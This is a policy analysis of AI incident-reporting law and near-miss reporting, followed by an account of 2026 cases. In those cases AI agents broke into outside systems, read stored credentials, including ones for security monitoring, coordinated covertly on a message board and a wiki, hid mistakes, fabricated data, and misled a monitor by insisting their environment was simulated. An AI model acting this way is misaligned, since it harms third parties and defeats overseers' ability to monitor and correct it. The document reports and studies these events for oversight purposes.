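| The chatbot helps, and the person poisons the relative | Serious incident |
| The chatbot helps, but the police arrest the person in time | Near miss after a guardrail failed |
| A guardrail blocks the request, and the person gives up | Near miss in which the guardrail worked |
| A guardrail blocks the same question from a crime novelist | False alarm |

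A successful block is usually a near miss at most, and often isn't one. The company's log entries may also be identical for someone planning a poisoning and a novelist writing about one. The code's definition of a near miss doesn't say how likely the serious incident had to be, so a company has a lot of room to decide that a block doesn't qualify.

A wrong block can cause a serious incident. For example, an AI system that sorts emergency calls might have a filter for violent content. If the filter blocks a caller's description of a stabbing, the ambulance could come late and the victim could die as a result. Under the Commission's draft, any function that doesn't perform as intended is a malfunction, and the death would make this one reportable.

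### Article 73: reports about high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. For stand-alone systems, this duty starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. Guidance on applying it was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendments to the Act, in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The draft is visibly unfinished, since several lists of examples end in an ellipsis and a sentence on when to involve outside assessors stops at a colon.

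The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines. A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several EU countries. Providers can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

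Under the draft guidance, an AI system is a cause of harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, as when the system's faulty analysis of a scan leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. When a block succeeds, there is normally no harm to trace to the system.

The third kind of harm in the list is a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require this breach to be "serious", which could have made many smaller events reportable, but the Commission interprets it to cover only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. Its example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. If a recruiter asks a hiring tool to reject everyone over 50 and the model refuses, as in the earlier example, no breach has occurred. Even if the model complied for a single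 vacancy, the provider could argue that the scale was too small.

The Commission says this narrow reading keeps authorities from receiving reports that need no action. That's a fair concern, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's first stated purpose for Article 73, to create an early warning system that reveals harmful patterns and important risks. A report that arrives after the first death can still protect later victims, but the evidence that might have helped the first victim was in the near misses, which providers don't have to report.

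After a serious incident, Article 73 forbids the provider to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. This can apply to tightening the guardrail that failed. The draft counts configuration changes, software updates, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files as relevant changes. The provider can still make an urgent fix, but it should notify the authorities first and keep a copy of the old settings. It should also suspend any scheduled deletion of the guardrail's log.

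The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date and time it was detected, and the date the company realised it was reportable. These dates would show an authority where a warning was held up. For example, if a system detected a problem on the day it happened but the company took three weeks to recognise it as reportable, the delay was probably in human review.

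Article 73 applies only in part to some high-risk systems. Medical devices, critical infrastructure and some financial services already have their own reporting rules, so under the AI Act their providers report only breaches of fundamental rights. Some of those rules cover potential as well as actual harm. Operators of essential services must report incidents that could significantly disrupt those services, and the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption.

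NIS2 also has its own definition of a near miss, which includes events that were prevented, and it lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. If a guardrail stopped an attempt to make a power company's AI agent shut down a substation, the company could therefore report the attempt through an official channel, but it would not have to.

### The AI Office as a recipient

Providers normally report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under the July 2026 amendment, providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises report to that office instead. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, these include systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The second group has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration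 of justice, and some systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions.

This should help with the problem, described earlier, that the company behind a model often has information that the company using it lacks. The AI Office can compare incidents across products that share a model, while 27 national authorities might each see only one or two of them.

But the amendment may change which country's authority receives the report. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a hiring tool discriminates against applicants in Spain and its provider's representative is in Ireland, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority but doesn't have to inform the Spanish one. It could still choose to, and probably would in a serious case.

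### The deployer's two duties

Article 26(5) of the Act contains two reporting duties for deployers, and one of them doesn't require any harm.

When a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission's draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer must take on the provider's reporting duties. A successful block doesn't trigger these duties, for the same reasons as under Article 73.

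The other is the duty, mentioned earlier, to suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities if there is reason to think it presents a risk. According to the European Commission's text of the article, this duty applies even if no one has been hurt.

A series of blocks could give a deployer such a reason. Suppose a guardrail catches the same dangerous recommendation from a medical system 40 times. If the guardrail catches 90% of these recommendations, about four others probably reached a doctor (40 × 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 4.4). In general, if a guardrail catches a share r of dangerous events and has blocked n of them, the expected number it has missed is:

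missed = n(1 − r) / r

The provider could reply that the guardrail is part of the system and that the system as a whole is safe. That would be a good answer if r were 99.99%, but a weak one if it were 90%. Deployers will rarely know r, so they should ask the provider for it before treating the blocks as reassuring.

This duty has two limits as a way to report near misses. It covers risks from using the system as instructed, so it fits a faulty recommendation much better than a user who asks for help with a crime. The deployer also has to stop using the system, which is a strong reason not to report something that a guardrail caught. A hospital or employer that depends on the system may well decide that the blocks don't amount to a risk.

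### The EU code for the most advanced models

General chatbots are mostly outside Article 73, but Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and report serious incidents. These are roughly the most capable models on the market. Providers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to between five and 15 companies.

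The code's deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

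Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, so someone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. A reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough to require a report. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its records for at least five years.

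The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, what the company is doing, and what it recommends the authorities do. Later reports must add an analysis of the causes, including the inputs, the model's outputs, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. They must also include patterns from the company's monitoring that are reasonably connected to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses".

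This is the only mention of near misses in the code's reporting fields, and it applies only after a serious incident. If a case like Tumbler Ridge happened in an EU country, the company would have no serious incident to report when it banned the account. After the attack, if it suspected that its model had contributed, it would have ten days to send an initial report, which would not need to include the earlier flags and refusals. Those would come in a later report, so the AI Office would learn about the near misses some time after the deaths.

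The code recognises part of this problem. According to one of its recitals, information leading up to a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the company finds out, so companies should track relevant information beforehand. A company that does this will have a record of its near misses, but it can keep that record to itself until a serious incident occurs.

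Some events fit none of the code's categories. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the example of OpenAI agents that filled a dormant German wiki with posts, apparently without a security breach or measurable harm.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal expected the form to include a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The draft form for high-risk systems has such a field.

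### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report what the law calls critical safety incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

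- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

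The item about deception doesn't require harm, and it doesn't say the deception has to succeed. Suppose a model doing routine coding work for its developer edits a log to hide what it did, and a separate monitor catches it. If the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer has to report it even though the safeguard worked. The rule excludes tests designed to provoke this behaviour, which is sensible because developers run them to find such problems.

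By contrast, SB 53 doesn't require a report when a classifier blocks a user's request for help making a nerve agent, however capable and determined the user seems. The law covers blocked attempts by the model but not by users. This makes some sense, because a model that deceives its developer may be running in thousands of places at once, and only the developer can examine it. A dangerous user is more naturally a matter for the police, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell them either.

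Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. A user's threat to attack a school is not a critical safety incident, so the rule would not have applied to the account that OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge.

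California requires much less information than the EU code does. Its form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could describe a deceptive model in three sentences, without any logs, and leave Cal OES with little to check. Members of the public can also report, through the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, so an employee or researcher can report something a company has decided not to. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

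New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes a similar approach. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The general reporting deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days, and reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered, among other things, a "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls that provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm followed. A developer might have had to report such a failure before anyone exploited it. But this version also dealt with failures, so a successful block would still not have required a report. The amended act largely adopts California's definitions.

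| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Treatment of a blocked attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | National authority or AI Office | Not reportable unless the block itself leads to serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 26(5): incidents | Deployer identifies a serious incident | Immediately; 24 hours in the draft guidance | Provider, then importer or distributor and authorities | Same as Article 73 |
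| AI Act, Article 26(5): risks | Normal use may present a risk | Without undue delay | Provider or distributor, and authority | Reportable if it reveals such a risk |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident with one of the most advanced models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Reportable only as background to a serious incident |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | A model's blocked deception may count; a user's blocked request doesn't |
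| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as SB 53 | 72 hours in general | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely the same as SB 53 |

### Counting crisis referrals and handing over to a person

Another California law, SB 243, makes a safeguard's action reportable in itself. It covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Since 1 January 2026, it has required operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols and includes the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The report must not include personal information about users.

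The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because, as the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases suggest, a single user may receive a great many. An operator that reports 60,000 referrals might have referred 60,000 people once each or 120 people 500 times each. The two situations call for very different responses, since someone who has ignored hundreds of referrals probably needs something else.

A rise in referrals could also mean that more users are in crisis, that the operator has more users, or that its detector has become more sensitive. The state could learn much more, without identifying anyone, if the operator also reported how many different people received a referral, how many received ten or more, and how many active users the service had.

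Regulators in China have considered requiring more than counts. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. If a user explicitly said they intended to kill or injure themselves, a human would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This was a consultation draft and didn't bind any company.

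The design addresses the weakness in the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases, where the chatbot kept sending its warnings back to the user. It doesn't look impossibly expensive either. If a service has a million users a day and one in 10,000 makes such a statement, staff would step into 100 conversations a day. At an hour each, that would take about 13 people working eight-hour shifts, plus some spare capacity for busy nights.

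But the staff would need training in crisis support, because an unprepared employee could do more harm than a well-tested chatbot. A rule that depends on an explicit statement would also miss people who only hint at their plans. Contacting the family could make things worse for some users, as with OpenAI's alerts to parents. OpenAI's option for adults to choose their own contact handles this problem better.

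### What the proposed reporting systems would collect

Researchers and international bodies have proposed broader reporting systems, which differ mainly in purpose. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) aims to make reports from different countries comparable. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as what happened, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, and the AI system involved. If a faulty model caused the same harm in five countries, a shared format would let someone find all five reports with one search.

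Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a similar set of components for mandatory reports in *AI Incidents* (2025), including the type of event, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. In an earlier paper, Dixon and Frase argued for combining mandatory reports with voluntary reports and reports from members of the public. The combination is useful because a company can see a spike in blocks, for example, while a parent may see a change in a child.

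Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim took a step back in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. They identify seven choices that the designer of any such system has to make:

- the policy goal
- who sends reports and who receives them
- what types of incident to report
- how far a risk must have materialised
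- how to enforce the duty
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what happens after a report

Whether a blocked attempt counts depends on how far a risk must have materialised before it has to be reported. Most of the laws above require a report only once serious harm has occurred. The threshold should depend on the policy goal. Waiting for harm makes sense if the aim is to punish companies or compensate victims, but not if the aim is to prevent the harm.

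*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, is the proposal that bears most directly on logs. They argue that existing reports leave out much of what an investigator would need to explain why an agent caused an incident. They separate three kinds of cause: how developers built the system, its surroundings (such as a malicious instruction in a web page), and the agent's own errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

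Suppose a guardrail stops an agent from emailing a customer list to a stranger. A report based only on the guardrail's record would state that an agent tried to leak data. The activity log might show that the agent had just read a web page with a hidden instruction to send the list. The company would then need to protect the agent from such pages, and other companies whose agents read them would want to know. If the agent had instead confused two people with the same surname, nobody outside the company would need a warning.

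None of these lists was designed mainly for blocked attempts, where the fields for harm and victims would be blank. A useful near-miss report would need to include which safeguard stopped the attempt, which ones had already failed, what would probably have happened next, and whether a person had confirmed that the danger was real.

### The case for reporting near misses

Aviation is the usual model for this kind of reporting. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain in Virginia as it approached Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

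The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send in roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year about unsafe situations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes names before sharing any report. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally does not penalize them, unless the event was a crime or an accident.

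The case for copying this in AI assumes that near misses share causes with serious incidents. That was plainly true of the two flights. It's also true when a guardrail catches a faulty output, because the formula above estimates how many faults got through from the number of blocks. It's less clear when a guardrail blocks a user. Many people who ask for something dangerous are curious, joking or testing the system, and may share only their wording with an attacker. So the assumption holds best for faults in models and agents, and for users whose intent a reviewer has examined.

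Near misses must also happen often enough, or early enough, to be useful before a disaster. Suppose one in 500 near misses of a certain kind ends in serious harm, and ten happen each month across the industry. An authority that hears only about serious incidents would wait an average of about four years for its first report. If it also heard about near misses, it would have ten reports after a month. This part of the argument seems right for almost any rare danger, and it is strongest for catastrophes like those in SB 53, because nobody would want to wait for even one to happen.

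Sending the reports outside the company also has to add something, since a company can learn from its own near misses without telling anyone, as United did. An outside body can connect events at different companies. For example, if three developers each block a few attempts to use the same trick to get past a filter, each may dismiss them as noise, while someone who sees all three reports could recognise a campaign. A fourth developer, whose filter doesn't catch the trick, would have no warning in its own log and so would benefit most from the outside reports, as TWA would have.

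Companies also have to be willing to report honestly. In aviation, a pilot who reports is protected from a penalty, and the report goes to an agency that can't impose one. The AI regimes don't separate reporting from enforcement in this way. The AI Office would both receive reports and enforce the Act, and California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. A company facing lawsuits like those against OpenAI has a reason to describe a near miss as vaguely as it can.

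A guardrail's software records events automatically, whereas a pilot has to notice a mistake, remember it and take the time to write it down. A law can therefore require an AI company to keep that record, and an inspector can later compare it with the company's reports. This means a mandatory system for AI could depend less on goodwill than aviation's voluntary one, but only if the record is complete and the company has kept it.

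### Volume, confidentiality and false alarms

The most practical objection is that authorities would receive more reports than they could read. The chatbot in the earlier illustration produced about 10,090 alerts a day, or 3.7 million a year, of which fewer than 1% were real. That is about 37 times as many reports as the aviation system gets from an entire country. The company could send only the real ones, but it would have to find them first.

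But an authority doesn't need every block. It would do better to ask for the attempts that got past at least one safeguard, because those came closest to causing harm and reveal a weakness that somebody can fix. Suppose users make 10,000 dangerous requests in a month, and a product has three safeguards that each miss 10% of what reaches them:

| What happens to the request | Number |
|---|---|
| The model refuses | 9,000 |
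| The model answers, but an output filter blocks the answer | 900 |
| Both fail, but a final check stops the resulting action | 90 |
| Nothing stops it | 10 |

If the company filed individual reports only for the 90 attempts stopped at the final check, and sent monthly totals for the rest, it would file over 99% fewer reports. Ten such companies would send an authority 10,800 reports a year, which about six full-time analysts could read at an hour each. The reports would also help the authority judge how close the system is to failing. If the final check misses 10% of the attempts that reach it, 90 stops suggest ten successes. The true number would probably be higher, because a request that gets past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next.

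This rule would miss a dangerous person if the model refused all of their requests. An AI regulator would be the wrong recipient for that signal anyway, because it can change a product but can't visit someone's home. Those cases should go to the company's reviewers and, if the threat is serious enough, to the police.

Even six analysts may be more than some authorities can spare now. When the EU published its code, the chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and said its employees constantly had to meet urgent deadlines. Requiring near-miss reports without adding staff could delay the reading of serious incident reports.

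Companies also reasonably worry about confidentiality, because a near-miss report may contain trade secrets, a user's private conversation, or instructions for getting past a safeguard that nobody has fixed yet. California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information. A near-miss system could use the same protections and leave out users' identities, since an authority rarely needs to know who the user was to understand why a filter failed.

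It's much harder to hide which AI company sent a report than which airline did. NASA can remove an airline's name because many airlines fly similar aircraft. The EU code's drafters expected it to apply to between five and 15 companies, whose products experts know well, so even a brief description of a feature could identify the company. Anonymity will therefore protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, which makes legal protection more important. A reasonable rule would bar authorities from basing a fine on a near-miss report if the company sent it promptly and hadn't been reckless, but would still let them investigate any actual harm.

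A company that improves its detector will report more near misses and could look more dangerous than a careless competitor. If regulators or journalists rank companies by these totals, companies will have a reason to detect less. NASA warns that its reports can't show how common a problem is, since they depend on who chooses to report. An AI authority would need to be equally careful, and should ask for the filter's threshold and version with any count.

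The authority could also require companies to have people check a random sample of their blocks and report the share that stopped dangerous attempts. If a company reports 5,000 blocks and finds that 30 in a sample of 200 stopped dangerous attempts, the authority can estimate that about 750 of the 5,000 did, with a margin of error of roughly 250. That estimate is imprecise but far more informative than the total number of blocks.

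These answers support requiring companies to report each near miss in which at least one safeguard failed, and to provide totals and a checked sample for everything else. They don't support requiring companies to report every block. The argument is still weakest on whether companies would report candidly to a body that can fine them. A government could test that cheaply by starting with a voluntary scheme run by an agency that can't punish anyone.

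Whoever receives the reports would also have to warn other developers quickly. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards and publishes a monthly safety bulletin. The Commission's draft guidance has only a single unfinished line about an alert system, and that system is for authorities. SB 53 requires a public summary once a year, starting in 2027, so other developers might wait up to a year to read about a problem reported just after a summary came out.

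## How AI developers report misbehaviour by their own models

When a model misbehaves in training or testing, its developer holds the logs and usually gets the first warning. Outsiders tend to find out only if the developer notices the problem, decides it matters and tells them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Outside researchers uncovered an OpenAI case that the company had not made public.

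The break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Developers run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switch off some of the safeguards that a released model would have. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it also removes warnings those safeguards could have produced. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. Without such safeguards, the companies depended on network alarms and on people who happened to look.

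### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a large online library of AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems while looking for material to help them solve test tasks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 servers, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

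OpenAI had several chances to notice that something was wrong:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's account describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
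| 5 July | After a crash, responders found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had taken control of a software store | They took the store offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC showed unusual activity on internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

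Agents that were supposed to work separately had started leaving notes for one another on a message board in the software store. The alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face, and the responders worked out that the agents were using the board and trying to move through the network. The warning was timely and specific, but the responders misjudged how much it mattered. They may have seen the hacking as expected behaviour because the agents were being tested on their hacking ability.

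OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. But responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access the next day.

The response on 19 July was much faster, but it still took five and a half hours, long enough for the intruding agents to read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Some were credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and these might have helped an intruder interfere with later alerts.

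OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

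The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) complains that OpenAI realised what had happened only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement. That order of events is correct, although OpenAI's own alert started the investigation that made the connection. Hugging Face's records then confirmed it. A victim with poorer monitoring might not have been able to confirm it.

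Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, initially praised OpenAI's collaboration, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By 25 July he was asking for "radical transparency", including the release of details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, published their own assessment of the models' behaviour the same day.

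The agents had also got into an application that another firm's customer ran on the cloud platform Modal, and into an account at a service OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI's timeline gives no dates for notifying those account holders or any regulator. State officials were asking questions by August. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

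### The German wiki

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that from 24 May 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were doing timed web-research tasks and used the site to pass one another answers and links. They left about 1,000 more posts on other sites.

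A moderator of the wiki noticed the posts in June and started deleting them, but the agents put up backup pages, and the moderator had no authority over the agents. On 21 June, somebody on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki, and the editing stopped the next day. This strongly suggests that someone at OpenAI found the problem and ended it, four weeks after the first post. The date when OpenAI first noticed the problem is not public.

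Nobody told the public until 4 September, 75 days later, when researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published a report. They based it on the wiki's edit history, which they had used to rebuild the deleted pages. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the following day. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI's legal team had not discouraged an investigation, which doesn't address when the leaders knew.

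OpenAI explained its handling of the behaviour: "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question." Misalignment is its term for AI behaviour that departs from human values and safety goals. The company normally reported such findings in research publications such as system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. A system card usually comes out with a new model, so misbehaviour by an unreleased model could go unpublished indefinitely.

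The research label may also have made it harder to connect two cases. Within about five weeks, people at OpenAI apparently saw agents leaving messages for one another in the company's software store and on a public wiki. It isn't public whether the same people knew about both. Someone who did might have been less likely to see the alert on 27 June as a quirk of one test.

### Anthropic's four incidents

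In Anthropic's cases, the test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Four models then attacked real targets:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
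- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026.

Anthropic found these incidents by searching old transcripts of its models' reasoning and actions. It scanned about 141,000 of them and announced the first three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. They contained the January incident, so the evidence of it had been in storage for about seven months.

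Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each transcript would have needed about 770,000 hours. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

That is fairly reassuring, but models can be poor judges of this kind of record. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly claimed that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

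Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude had discounted evidence that they were real and had pursued its tasks recklessly. Anthropic says its first analysis was weaker partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. That trade-off seems acceptable, since the affected organisations needed to know about the intrusion whichever explanation was right, and Anthropic published the correction.

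| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known internal sign | Late May | Date not public; browsing from OpenAI's network began on 21 June | Date of the first scan not given; fourth incident found in August |
| Delay before someone acted | Nearly eight weeks before OpenAI began shutting down the tests | Four weeks from the first post to the last edits | About seven months for the January incident; not given for the others |
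| Notice to affected parties | Hugging Face on 20 July; no dates for the other account holders | No date public | Anthropic reports notifying all of them, without giving dates |
| Notice to regulators | No date in OpenAI's timeline | No date public | No date given |
| Notice to the public | 21 July | 4 September, by outside researchers | 30 July for three, September for the fourth |

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

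On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, together with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it, and it then goes on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
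| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Security, legal duties and the need to let a software maker fix a flaw first can delay the details. The company says it prefers to disclose a case even when its significance is unclear. An employee who is overruled can go to senior leadership.

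The six reports show what OpenAI thinks qualifies. All of them involve unreleased research models or training runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*:

- A research model added instructions to its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
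- An internal model used an access key that someone had accidentally exposed online, failed to find the earnings figures it wanted, and made them up.
- Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Research models used OpenAI's software store to exchange requests and answers between separate training tasks.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public sites, despite instructions to use only local files.

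All of these cases did far less damage than the one at Hugging Face, and most would probably never have become public under a rule that required serious harm before disclosure. The framework's main strength is that it covers such cases. OpenAI took about 11 months to publish the oldest one, which dates from October 2025, so a six-day or 12-day target would be a very large improvement.

But the targets seem to apply mostly to cases in which nobody outside OpenAI was affected. The Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the track with no fixed deadline, and the wiki episode might have too, since it involved other people's websites. Publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, which is a good reason to delay the full account of a break-in but not a two-sentence notice that an incident has occurred. OpenAI issued such a notice within a day in July, before it had a framework.

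If OpenAI had put the wiki episode on the 12-day track when the editing stopped, it would have published its account in the second week of July. That would have been about eight weeks before the outside researchers published theirs, and around the time the agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

If the time limit starts only once reviewers have chosen a track, the framework doesn't restrict how long a warning can stay with staff who don't recognise it. Such waits made up most of the delay before the Hugging Face disclosure.

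No one outside OpenAI helps decide what qualifies for reporting. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was reporting voluntarily because the industry has no explicit disclosure standards.

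Outsiders can sometimes check a company's account if the models left public traces. The Nightingale Collective did this with the wiki. According to the AI Incident Database, researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face case on 25 September. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked its account of a model that hid its mistakes during training.

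### Other procedures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

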